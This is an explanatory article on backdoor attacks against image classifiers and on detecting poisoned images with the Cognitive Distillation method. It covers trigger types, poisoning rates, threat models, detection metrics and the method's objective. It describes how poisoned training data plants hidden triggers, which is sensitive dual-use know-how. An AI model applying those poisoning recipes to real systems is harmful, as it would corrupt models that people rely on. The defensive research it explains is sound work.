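# Detecting backdoored images by the patterns a classifier relies on

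## How image backdoors work and what the defender knows

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of an image, and a target label, which is the class the model outputs whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. On ordinary images, the backdoored model is about as accurate as a model without a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a classifier of US street signs, which classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. With triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, accuracy on clean signs dropped by less than 1%.

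One way to defend against a backdoor is to find which part of a single image the classifier relies on. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method of this kind called Cognitive Distillation (CD). It searches for the smallest part of an image that is enough to preserve the model's output, and treats the image as suspect if that part is unusually small. Whether this works depends on how the backdoor got into the model, what the trigger looks like and how much the defender knows.

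### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A deep neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function.

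Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, divide such a network into two parts. A feature extractor turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, the deep features, which summarise what the network has picked up from the picture. The final layer then turns the features into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the logit for class $i$ is

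$$z_i = w_i^{\top} f(x) + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and the constant that belong to that class. A last step rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model outputs the class with the highest probability.

The training algorithm compares the model's predictions with the labels in the training set and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. If something in the images reliably predicts the label, training will strengthen the link between the two, whether that something is the outline of a horse or a mark that an attacker put there.

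### Poisoning the training data

Suppose an attacker can alter 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They stamp the same small patch onto each one and change its label to "horse". In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the altered image is

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $p$ is the patch, $\odot$ is multiplication pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The poisoning rate, the share of training images that carry the trigger, is 2,500 / 50,000, or 5%.

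The victim now trains on all 50,000 images in the usual way. The model learns the ten classes from the 47,500 clean images. The other 2,500 show ships, cats and trucks that share only the patch and the label "horse". The patch is the only useful clue to that label, so the model learns to associate the two. Huang and colleagues describe this as two tasks that a network learns in parallel without much interference, and cite earlier findings that networks learn the backdoor task much faster than the ordinary one.

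They ran an attack of this type at a 5% poisoning rate on ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network. The resulting model classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly and gave the target label to 100% of the images with the trigger. (The 87.6% is modest for this network. Huang and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly varying the training images, because it can weaken the attacks.)

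Attackers can often succeed by poisoning far less than 5% of the training images. At a rate of 1%, most of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tried still succeeded at least 90% of the time. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned pictures in a face recognition set of around 600,000 to get a success rate above 90%. That is less than one image in ten thousand, but this fraction makes the poisoning look somewhat smaller than it was. The set covered 1,283 people, with roughly 470 pictures each, so 50 extra pictures under one name would equal about a tenth of a typical person's pictures.

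### What a trigger can look like

The patch is the simplest trigger and the easiest for a person to spot. Much of the later work on attacks has focused on hiding the trigger better.

Chen and colleagues blended a second picture into the whole image. If $k$ is the second picture and $x$ the original, the result is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, and a small $\alpha$ leaves $k$ only faintly visible. One of their pictures was a Hello Kitty cartoon, which later researchers have kept using. The attacker can use a different blend strength in training than at test time. In a variant with sunglasses as the trigger, Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into 57 training pictures at 20% strength, which made them hard to see, and used them at full strength at test time. The attack worked more than 90% of the time, and an attacker could carry it out by wearing a pair of sunglasses.

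A style filter changes the look of the entire photograph instead of adding an object or picture to it. Huang and colleagues use Nashville, an Instagram filter, in their tests. Any photograph that has gone through the filter carries the trigger.

A warp moves pixels around instead of recolouring them. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a coarse grid of control points over the image, shifts each point slightly in a random direction, and interpolates so that the whole picture bends smoothly. The attacker draws the shifts once and applies the same bend to every image. When human inspectors tried to separate altered from genuine images, the warp fooled them 28% of the time, while none of four older triggers, including patches and blends, fooled them more than 8% of the time.

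Sample-specific triggers differ from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) strictly defines them so that no two different images may carry the same trigger, and builds them with an encoder network borrowed from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in pictures. According to *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), the encoder hides a short text string representing the target label in each image, as invisible noise that varies with the image. A defender who searches the training set for one recurring pixel pattern will not find it. Huang and colleagues use the term more loosely and also count the warp and the Nashville filter as sample-specific, because each applies a fixed operation that changes the pixels of every image differently.

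Clean-label attacks are defined by how the poisoned images are labelled, not by how the trigger looks. In the CIFAR-10 example above, anyone who looked through the training set would notice ships labelled "horse". A clean-label attacker alters only pictures of horses and leaves their labels unchanged. However, a model can learn to classify these pictures from the horse and ignore the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes how Turner, Tsipras and Madry addressed this by using small calculated distortions, or images synthesised by a generative model, so that the picture still looks correctly labelled but its own content is less useful for identifying the class. The attacker must also alter a large share of one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so poisoning 5% of the whole training set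 means altering half of the horses. The attack is also less reliable. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, it worked on 98.4% of triggered images with ResNet-18 but on only 53.6% with another network, GoogLeNet.

*BDFirewall* (2025) groups triggers differently, by what they do to the image: some replace pixels outright, some mix with the features of the whole image, and some are nearly imperceptible but fragile, so that a little noise disrupts them. A patch covers a few pixels, while a blend, a filter or a warp can change all of them. It is therefore not obvious why a defence that measures how much of an image the model relies on, and searches for suspiciously small patterns, should find a trigger as large as the image.

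### Who controls what

A claim that a defence works only makes sense relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what the defender has to work with. Threat models vary considerably across papers on backdoors.

BadNets considers an attacker who can change the training data, the training procedure or the model's weights, because the victim either outsources training to another company or downloads a finished model. Chen and colleagues consider a much weaker attacker, who can add a few pictures to the training set, perhaps as an insider on the team that collects the data, but doesn't know the model's design or the rest of the data.

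In Cognitive Distillation, Huang and colleagues assume an attacker closer to the weaker kind, who can poison the training data but has no access to the training process. The defender controls every step of training but does not know the trigger, the target label, the poisoning rate or which training images are clean. This describes a team that trains in-house on a large dataset it has scraped or bought. It excludes attackers who tamper with the weights of a finished model. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such tampering may leave no clear signature in the training data.

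The threat model also affects which attacks a test covers. Nguyen and Tran designed their warp for an attacker who controls training. Models trained on warped images in the ordinary way learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and an existing defence exposed them easily. So Nguyen and Tran added training images with random warps and correct labels, which forced the model to respond only to one particular warp. An attacker limited to basic data poisoning does not have this training scheme. Huang and colleagues therefore used the warp without it, found the attack too weak, and raised the control grid from 4 by 4 points to 32 by 32 to make it succeed. Nguyen and Tran had found their warp almost invisible only with grids smaller than 6 by 6. The "WaNet" in tests of Cognitive Distillation is a cruder attack than the original, so good results against it do not necessarily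 carry over to the original.

### Four tasks for a defender

People use "backdoor detection" for several jobs that call for different tools.

Detecting a backdoored model means deciding whether a given network contains a backdoor. Yu and colleagues built a scanner that does this from the weights and constants of the final layer, without using any images. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, it caught 97.17% of them and raised a false alarm on 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. The scanner classifies whole models, so its results don't show a defender which images to remove from a training set.

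Reconstructing a trigger means recovering the pattern that activates the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a tool from 2019, searches for a patch that makes the model assign images to a given class. It repeats this for every class and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small patch. The search is slow when there are many classes. Yu and colleagues report that it takes more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

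Repairing a model means removing the backdoor while keeping the model accurate, for example by deleting suspicious neurons or by further training. Repair often depends on the other tasks, since it helps to know which images or neurons are responsible for the backdoor.

Pattern extraction is used to detect backdoored images, which means deciding whether a particular image contains a trigger. The extracted pattern may also show where the trigger is in the image, which can help with reconstructing it, but the method only classifies images and does not change the model.

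A defender can use the extraction method before final training or at test time. Before final training, the defender trains a first model on all the suspect data, including any backdoored images, then runs the extraction on every training image, discards the suspicious ones and trains the final model on the rest. The first model has to learn the backdoor because the method measures what a model relies on, and a model that has never learned the backdoor does not rely on the trigger. At test time, the model is already in use, and the defender checks images as they come in. For this case, Huang and colleagues also assume that the defender has a small set of images known to be clean, which is used to establish what a normal result looks like. In their experiments, this set was 1% of the clean training set, or about 500 images for CIFAR-10.

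### Measuring the attack and the defence

Two figures describe how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label. Take 1,000 test images in ten equal classes. If the model classifies 870 correctly, its clean accuracy is 87%. The attacker then adds the trigger to the 900 images outside the target class. If the model assigns 882 of them to the target label, the ASR is 98%. The other 100 are left out because even a model without a backdoor would assign most of them to the target label. Abbasi and colleagues' formula averages over all test images, so it would give such a model an ASR of about 10% on this set.

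Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, of which 50 carry the trigger and 950 are clean. The detector gives each image a suspicion score, and the defender flags every image that scores above some threshold. If this flags 45 of the backdoor images and 95 of the clean ones, the true positive rate (TPR) is 45 / 50, or 90%, and the false positive rate (FPR) is 95 / 950, or 10%.

Even with these rates, two thirds of the 140 images the defender flagged are innocent. If only 10 of the 1,000 images had carried the trigger, the same rates would give 9 correct flags and 99 false ones. Missed images also matter. On the full CIFAR-10 set, a TPR of 90% would leave 250 of the 2,500 poisoned images in place, and Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 to plant a backdoor using their much larger face dataset.

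Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often also report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold). It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoor image as more suspicious than a random clean one. For example, two backdoor images scored 0.9 and 0.6 and three clean ones scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 form six pairs. The backdoor image has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it covers all thresholds, but a defender who has to discard images still needs to pick one threshold without knowing how many backdoor images there are.

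## Extracting the decisive pattern from one image

Cognitive Distillation (CD) replaces as much of an image as it can with a plain colour while keeping the model's output nearly the same. The part that has to stay is called the cognitive pattern. CD finds it by optimisation, as in training, but adjusts a mask for that single image while the network's weights stay fixed.

### The objective

The mask $m$ holds one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it. One mask value covers all three colour values of its pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 mask values for its 3,072 numbers. CD combines the original image $x$ and the mask into a composite image:

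$$x_{cp} = x \odot m + (1-m) \odot \delta$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a random colour, given as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. Huang and colleagues call it a noise vector, but it fills the replaced area with a single flat colour. CD draws a new colour at every step of the optimisation.

Mask values between 0 and 1 mix the pixel with the random colour. If a red pixel (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) has a mask value of 0.8 and the random colour is (0.2, 0.6, 0.4), the red value in the composite is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.20 for green and 0.16 for blue. The cognitive pattern can therefore contain altered versions of the original pixels.

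CD searches for the mask that minimises

$$\|f(x)-f(x_{cp})\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\,TV(m).$$

Here $f$ is the output the defender wants to preserve, which is the logits in CD-L and the deep features in CD-F. The L1 norm, $\|\cdot\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. The defender sets the positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in advance.

The first term measures how much the output changes when the model receives the composite instead of the original. Suppose a model with three classes gives logits of 4.0, 1.0 and −2.0 for the original and 3.5, 1.2 and −1.8 for the composite. The term is then 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. The first class has the highest logit both times, so comparing only the predicted labels would show no difference. CD is stricter because it penalizes changes in any class's logit.

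The second term is the mask norm, which is the sum of the mask values, multiplied by $\alpha$. Each pixel that CD keeps in full adds $\alpha$ to this term, so keeping it is only worthwhile if replacing it would change the output by more than $\alpha$.

The third term is the total variation of the mask, which measures its roughness. It is usually the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. A single pixel with value 1, surrounded by zeros, differs from its four neighbours and has a total variation of 4. Six pixels of value 1 scattered over the image have a total variation of 24, but only 10 if they form a two-by-three block. The term therefore favours compact regions over scattered dots.

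The first term stops CD from removing the whole image, and the other two are what make it remove anything at all. With all three, CD should keep only what Huang and colleagues describe as the minimum information sufficient for the prediction. In practice, an optimisation like this finds a small sufficient pattern, but not necessarily the smallest.

### Why the replaced pixels get a random colour

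Huang and colleagues explain their objective by building it up in three versions. The simplest fills the removed pixels with zeros, which makes them black, and has no smoothing term:

$$\|f(x)-f(x \odot m)\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1$$

This version fails for dark pixels. A black pixel looks the same whether CD keeps it or removes it, so CD can set its mask value to 0 and lower the objective by $\alpha$ without affecting the output. When Huang and colleagues tried this on images with a black-and-white BadNets patch, the mask kept the patch's white pixels and left out the dark ones. This version is also unsuitable for clean photographs, such as those of a horse and a peacock in the same test, where dark pixels can be an important part of the animal.

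This could affect detection as well as the look of the masks. The mask norm should measure how much of the image the model relies on, but with a black fill it also depends on how dark the relevant parts are. A clean picture of a black horse could have a small mask norm and cause a false alarm.

The second version fills the removed pixels with the random colour:

$$\|f(x)-f(x \odot m + (1-m)\odot\delta)\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1$$

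Consider a nearly black pixel with a brightness of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing it with black changes it by 0.05. Replacing it with a random brightness changes it by about 0.45 on average, compared to 0.50 for a white pixel. CD can no longer drop dark pixels for free. (The treatment still isn't perfectly even, since a mid-grey pixel changes by only 0.25 on average.)

Drawing a new colour at each step also matters, because the mask then has to preserve the output against many different backgrounds. A fixed grey fill would solve the problem for black pixels but create the same problem for grey ones. A single random colour kept throughout might happen to suit a particular mask, for example by looking like the sky behind an aeroplane.

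With the random colour, the masks also showed the black pixels of the trigger and the dark parts of the horse and the peacock. The third version adds the smoothing term, which completes the objective above. Its masks trace the outline of the main object, so they are easier for a person to read. Huang and colleagues support these design choices with masks for a few randomly selected CIFAR-10 images, not with detection scores for each version. The argument about dark pixels doesn't depend on those examples, but the examples don't show how much each change improves detection.

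### The algorithm step by step

Given a trained model and one image, a defender can run CD as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights. Run the original image through the model once and store the output, either the logits or the deep features.
2. Assign an adjustable number $u$ to each pixel. Turn it into a mask value with a scaled tanh function, such as $m = (\tanh(u)+1)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1.
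3. Draw a random colour $\delta$.
4. Build the composite image from the original, the mask and the random colour.
5. Run the composite through the model and calculate the three terms of the objective.
6. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change in each $u$ would affect the total, and adjust every $u$ to reduce it. The optimiser is Adam, with a learning rate (which controls the size of the adjustments) of 0.1.
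7. Go back to the mask calculation in step 2, keeping the adjusted numbers, until there have been 100 adjustments.
8. Add up the values of the final mask to get the mask norm.

Adam is a standard algorithm that bases each adjustment on running averages of past gradients, the numbers that describe how the total would respond to small changes. Two constants control how long these averages last. Huang and colleagues set both to 0.1, while the usual defaults are 0.9 and 0.999. At 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the latest gradient. (Adam's constants also go by the names $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but they have nothing to do with the smoothing constant $\beta$.)

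The other settings depend on the dataset. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and the ImageNet subset contains 100,000 larger photographs in 200 classes. CelebA contains faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as blond hair. Huang and colleagues used CelebA to look for biases rather than backdoors, and ran only CD-L on it.

| Dataset | $\alpha$ for CD-L | $\alpha$ for CD-F | $\beta$ | CD steps | Training epochs |
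|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| CelebA | 0.001 | – | 1,000 | 300 | 10 |

The learning rate for the faces was also slightly lower, at 0.075. These are large differences for a single method, so a defender with a new dataset can't assume the CIFAR-10 values will work.

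### Differences in the released code

Huang and colleagues released their software as *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*. Its README gives an example with the settings for CD-L on CIFAR-10, where the paper's constant $\alpha$ is named `gamma`. Users can change the mask's norm with the setting `p`, which is 1 in the example, for the L1 norm.

A more important difference is that the README computes the picture of the cognitive pattern as the image multiplied by the mask, without the random colour. Removed pixels therefore appear black, so a black pixel that CD kept looks the same as one it removed. This only affects the picture, because the README computes it after the optimisation. Still, it is better to inspect the mask itself when the trigger is dark.

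The README does not specify whether the code sums or averages the terms of the objective, which can change the effect of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a factor of a thousand. The published settings make a sum more plausible. If the code sums the mask values, as the formula indicates, keeping a whole CIFAR-10 image adds a penalty of 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.24, which is large enough to compete with changes of a few units in the logits. If it averages them, the penalty is only 0.01, and CD would remove almost nothing that the model uses.

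The opposite is true for the smoothing term. With a plain sum and $\beta$ = 10, keeping a single isolated pixel would add 10 × 4 = 40 to the loss through smoothing alone, about four times as much as keeping the entire image. CD would then rarely isolate a small patch, but the published masks do show small patches. The code probably averages the smoothing term over the pixels or otherwise scales it down. These are inferences from the settings, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the source code, including how it computes the first term. Averaging the changes over CIFAR-10's ten logits instead of summing them would have the same effect as multiplying both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by ten.

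### An example with 16 pixels

A made-up example shows how the objective separates images with a trigger from images without one. It uses one 4 by 4 pixel image of each kind, sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, leaves out the smoothing term, and only allows mask values of 0 and 1.

In the backdoor image, one trigger pixel is enough to activate the backdoor. If CD keeps that pixel and replaces the other 15, the output changes by only 0.2. In the clean image, the model recognises an object from six pixels. If CD keeps all six and replaces the rest, the output also changes by 0.2, but if it keeps only one of the six, the output changes by 5.0.

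| Image | Pixels kept | Change in output | Mask penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1 trigger pixel | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Backdoor | all 16 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Clean | 1 object pixel | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Clean | 6 object pixels | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clean | all 16 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The optimal mask keeps one pixel of the backdoor image and six pixels of the clean one, so their mask norms are 1 and 6. A defender who flags images with a mask norm below 3, for example, would catch only the backdoor image.

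CD finds only that the rest of the image makes little difference to the output. It does not use any information about whether the pixel belongs to a trigger, so it would give the same result for a clean image that the model recognises from one pixel, and the defender would flag that image by mistake.

### Choosing α and β

The same example shows that CD fails to separate the two images if $\alpha$ is too small or too large. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, keeping all 16 pixels gives a loss of 0.16, which is lower than the 0.21 for keeping the trigger pixel alone or the 0.26 for keeping the six object pixels. CD therefore keeps everything in both images, and both mask norms are 16. With $\alpha$ = 1, the penalty per pixel is so large that keeping one pixel of the clean image gives a lower loss (6.0) than keeping six (6.2), and both mask norms are 1.

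Any $\alpha$ between 0.02 and 0.96 gives the same mask norms as before, 1 and 6. Real masks contain intermediate values, so they would change more gradually with $\alpha$.

Huang and colleagues found a similar result when they tested five values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5%, and averaged the results over several networks. Detection was stable against every attack for values from 0.005 to 0.05. At 0.01, the masks for clean images covered only the main object.

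"Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image" suggests that a defender run CD on a small number of images and look at the masks before choosing $\alpha$. If the masks for ordinary photographs cover nearly everything, $\alpha$ is too low, and if they have shrunk to a few dots on the object, it is too high. The defender doesn't need to know which images are clean, because at a poisoning rate of 5% a random sample of 20 would contain about one backdoor image. However, somebody has to judge what the main object is, which would be harder for satellite images or tissue samples than for pictures of horses.

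The smoothing constant $\beta$ matters less for detection. Huang and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100, and detection hardly changed. Low values gave sparse masks of scattered pixels, while high values gave smooth masks that matched the object's shape better. A defender who only needs the mask norm can worry less about $\beta$, but a higher value may help one who wants to inspect the masks to work out what the model is responding to.

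### Logits or deep features

The final layer calculates the logits from the deep features, so a composite image that reproduces the features exactly also reproduces the logits. However, different features can produce the same logits. CD-F tries to preserve all of the features, even where a change would not affect the logits, so it may keep pixels that have no influence on the prediction. This could make backdoor images look more like clean ones.

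The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Across the attacks and datasets that Huang and colleagues tested, CD-L had an average AUROC of 96.45% on the training sets and 94.90% on the test sets, compared with 92.66% and 91.74% for CD-F. CD-F did slightly better on the traffic signs, where both methods scored above 99%.

CD-L is therefore the better default for a classifier. CD-F could be useful for a feature extractor that has no final layer yet, such as one a defender has downloaded to build a classifier on. The value of $\alpha$ has to match the scale of the output the defender chooses. The published $\alpha$ values for CD-F are a tenth of those for CD-L, and a network with unusually large logits might also need a different value.

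### How CD differs from LIME and Meaningful Perturbation

Well before CD, researchers looked for the parts of an input that drive a prediction. Two earlier methods are similar enough to CD to be worth comparing with it.

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier for similar inputs. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It hides various combinations of them and records how the classifier's score for a chosen class changes. Then it fits a linear model to these results, which gives each superpixel a weight. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

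$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$, $\pi_x$ defines which inputs count as close to the image $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) illustrates LIME with a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. The classifier was right 92.4% of the time on the test set, but LIME showed that it relied on a quirk of the dataset and wouldn't work on real documents. Similarly, a backdoored image classifier's accuracy on clean images doesn't show how it responds to the trigger.

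LIME's advantage is that it only needs the model's outputs, while CD needs gradients and therefore access to the model itself. But LIME depends on how well its simple model imitates the real one, and on which variations of the input it happens to sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. CD also has a random element, the changing colour, but it tests every mask on the actual network. It can also keep or remove single pixels, while LIME treats each superpixel as a unit and so can't separate a small trigger from any background in the same superpixel.

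Meaningful Perturbation is closer to CD. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wanted to find the part of an image most responsible for a decision, using explicit changes to the image so that others could test the explanation. Their method also optimises a mask. In simplified form, it minimises

$$f_c(\Phi(x,m)) + \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2 R(m).$$

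Here $\Phi(x,m)$ is the image after deleting the pixels where the mask is low, for example by blurring them, and $f_c$ is the model's score for a chosen class $c$. The second term penalises the size of the deleted area, and $R(m)$ penalises a rough mask. The full formula in Fong and Vedaldi's supplementary materials also averages the score over shifted copies of the image, and can sum the scores of several classes. Their method looks for a small deletion that sharply lowers the score for, say, "cat", whereas CD looks for a small part of the image that preserves the output when the rest is removed.

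Huang and colleagues summarise the formula differently. In their comparison table, Meaningful Perturbation minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the prediction for the altered image is from the chosen class. Taken literally, this would keep the cat recognisable, and because the formula also penalises deletion, the best solution would usually be to delete almost nothing. Fong and Vedaldi's formula better describes what the method does.

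Suppose an attacker has blended a faint cartoon into the whole image, and any small piece of it is enough to activate the backdoor. CD can preserve the prediction by keeping just one piece, whereas a deletion method would have to remove nearly every piece to destroy it, so the deleted area would be large. In a clean picture of a horse, deleting only the head might be enough to lower the score for "horse". The size of the deletion could therefore be a poor or even misleading sign of a backdoor. This thought experiment suggests why preserving the output is a natural choice for a detector.

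| Method | What it searches for | Needs a chosen class? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input | yes | a weight for each superpixel |
| Meaningful Perturbation | a small deletion that lowers a class score | yes | a mask of deleted pixels |
| CD | a small part that preserves the whole output | no | a mask of kept pixels |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that CD needs no class label. They argue that a defender using Meaningful Perturbation to detect backdoor images would have to know the target label in advance. This seems overstated, because the defender could use the class the model predicts, which for a successful backdoor image is the target label. Huang and colleagues do this themselves when they run two other detectors at test time. Not needing a label is more of an advantage for CD-F, since deep features do not belong to any class.

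CD also resembles Neural Cleanse in optimising a mask, but it looks for one pattern per image rather than one per class.

### What it costs

For each image, CD runs the model forwards and backwards 100 times, plus one forward run to record the original output. Running it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 5 million passes in each direction. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs, with one pass in each direction per image per epoch, which comes to 3 million. A CD pass can take somewhat less computation than a training pass, because the software doesn't have to calculate how to adjust the weights. Even so, checking the training set takes about as much computation as training the model, or more.

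A defender who then discards the suspicious images and trains a new model needs around 220 passes per image (60 for the first model, 100 for CD and 60 for the second model) instead of 60. CD also takes 100 passes per image on the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset, where training a model takes 40 and 200 passes respectively.

The search for biases in CelebA took much more computation relative to training. Training took 10 epochs, while CD used 300 steps for each attribute. Each attribute has its own classifier and needs its own masks, so covering all 40 takes 12,000 passes per image.

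The comparison is less favourable at test time. Classifying an image normally takes one forward pass. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward one, CD needs roughly 200 times as much computation per image. The released code processes images in batches, which speeds up processing on a graphics card but doesn't reduce the number of calculations. The extra computation may be acceptable for a system that handles a few hundred images a day, but much less so for one that has to respond to a video stream in real time.

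## What the extracted patterns show

Huang and colleagues used CD to find out what backdoored models rely on. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of eleven attacks, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and extracted patterns from clean and backdoor training images. The patterns from backdoor images were much smaller, even when the trigger covered the whole image.

### Small patterns from large triggers

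The table lists the eleven attacks, with the ASR that each one reached on ResNet-18.

| Attack | Trigger | Extent | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch with a grid pattern | patch | 100% |
| Trojan | patch with a watermark | patch | 98.4% |
| Dynamic | pixels that a generator network picks for each image | a few pixels | 100% |
| Blend | faint Hello Kitty picture | full image | 100% |
| CL (clean-label) | patch plus calculated noise | full image | 98.4% |
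| DFST | change of style by a generative network | full image | 100% |
| FC | optimised noise | full image | 99.6% |
| Nashville | Instagram filter | full image | 99.0% |
| SIG | periodic signal | full image | 99.8% |
| Smooth | pattern with smoothed frequencies | full image | 95.2% |
| WaNet | warp | full image | 98.4% |

In a clean photograph, the mask covered a large area that matched the main object. The model in this example had a BadNets backdoor, but without the patch it still relied on the content of the picture.

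For BadNets, Trojan and Dynamic, the patterns showed the trigger, and the masks highlighted its key part. This is expected because the pattern can't be large if the model relies only on a trigger of a few pixels.

The results for the other eight attacks are more surprising. A blended Hello Kitty changes pixels all over the image, but the mask kept only faint, scattered pixels that had little to do with the main object. The same was true of the filter, the warp and the other full-image triggers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model ignored the real content of these pictures and also a large part of the trigger. (CL is a borderline case. It counts as a full-image trigger because of the added noise, but a model could learn to rely on the patch alone.)

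These observations come from example images, but the mask norms for the full training sets are consistent with them. For each of the eleven attacks, a random backdoor image had a smaller mask norm than a random clean one more than 95% of the time. The two groups still overlap a little, so some clean images have smaller patterns than some backdoor images.

"Small" here means that the mask norm is low, which depends on how many pixels CD keeps and how much of each. A mask with 400 pixels at a value of 0.1 has a norm of 40, the same as a mask that keeps 40 pixels in full. A pattern can therefore be small by this measure and still extend over a large part of the image.

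### Training with part of the trigger

If a model relies on only part of a trigger, an attacker might not need the rest. Huang and colleagues tested this by training new models on cut-down versions of the triggers.

They started with the CD mask for each backdoor training image and binarised it at 0.05, which means that values above this threshold became 1 and the rest became 0. Then they combined the backdoor image $x_{bd}$ with the clean original $x$:

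$$x'_{bd} = m \odot x_{bd} + (1-m) \odot x$$

Here $m$ is the binarised mask. The new image keeps the pixel with the trigger where $m$ is 1 and restores the original pixel where $m$ is 0. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in the clean photograph and 0.60 after blending in Hello Kitty. It stays at 0.60 if its mask value before binarisation is 0.08, and returns to 0.50 if that value is 0.03.

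For the eight full-image attacks, this reduced the trigger from 100% to about 40% of the image (around 410 of the 1,024 pixels). The threshold of 0.05 is very low, so a pixel that CD had replaced almost entirely with the random colour could still count as part of the trigger. This helps explain why the share is so large for a pattern that is supposed to be suspiciously small.

Huang and colleagues report that they could simplify every trigger without losing much of the ASR, and that the ASR of FC, SIG and WaNet rose slightly. These three had little room to improve, since they had already reached 99.6%, 99.8% and 98.4% in the main experiments. Gains this small could easily be random variation between training runs.

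Huang and colleagues reduced the trigger only in the training images and used the full trigger at test time. The experiment therefore shows that part of the trigger in each training image is enough to install a backdoor that the full trigger activates. It doesn't show that the reduced trigger would also activate the backdoor at test time.

CD provides some evidence on that second point. If the composite of a backdoor image gives nearly the same logits as the original, the remaining part of the trigger must be enough to activate the backdoor, at least against a plain background. This doesn't test the reduced trigger on a normal photograph, where it would have to compete with the photograph's own content.

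There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 40%. Each training image has its own mask, so one image might keep Hello Kitty's ear and another her bow. Across 2,500 poisoned images, the model could have trained on most or all of the trigger, even though no single image contained the whole thing. Huang and colleagues also compared the simplified triggers only with the full ones. A random 40% of each trigger might have worked just as well, and if so, the experiment would be little evidence that CD had found the most important part.

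### Is the backdoor simpler to learn?

Huang and colleagues attribute the small patterns to the simple link between a trigger and its target label. A horse can face left or right, stand on grass or snow, and be black, brown or white, so a model needs features that hold up across all this variation to recognise horses. With a trigger, the same cartoon or filter always goes with the same label, so the model can use the simplest clue in the trigger instead of memorising all of it.

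This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. Huang and colleagues found that mask norms are smaller for backdoor images and that models still learn the backdoor from partial triggers, but neither result measures how simple the link is. They introduce the idea as a conjecture, then list it among their findings a few paragraphs later.

The best support for the view that the backdoor task is simpler than the ordinary one comes from outside these experiments. Networks learn the backdoor task faster, as one would expect if it were simpler, and training speed doesn't depend on CD or on the size of the masks.

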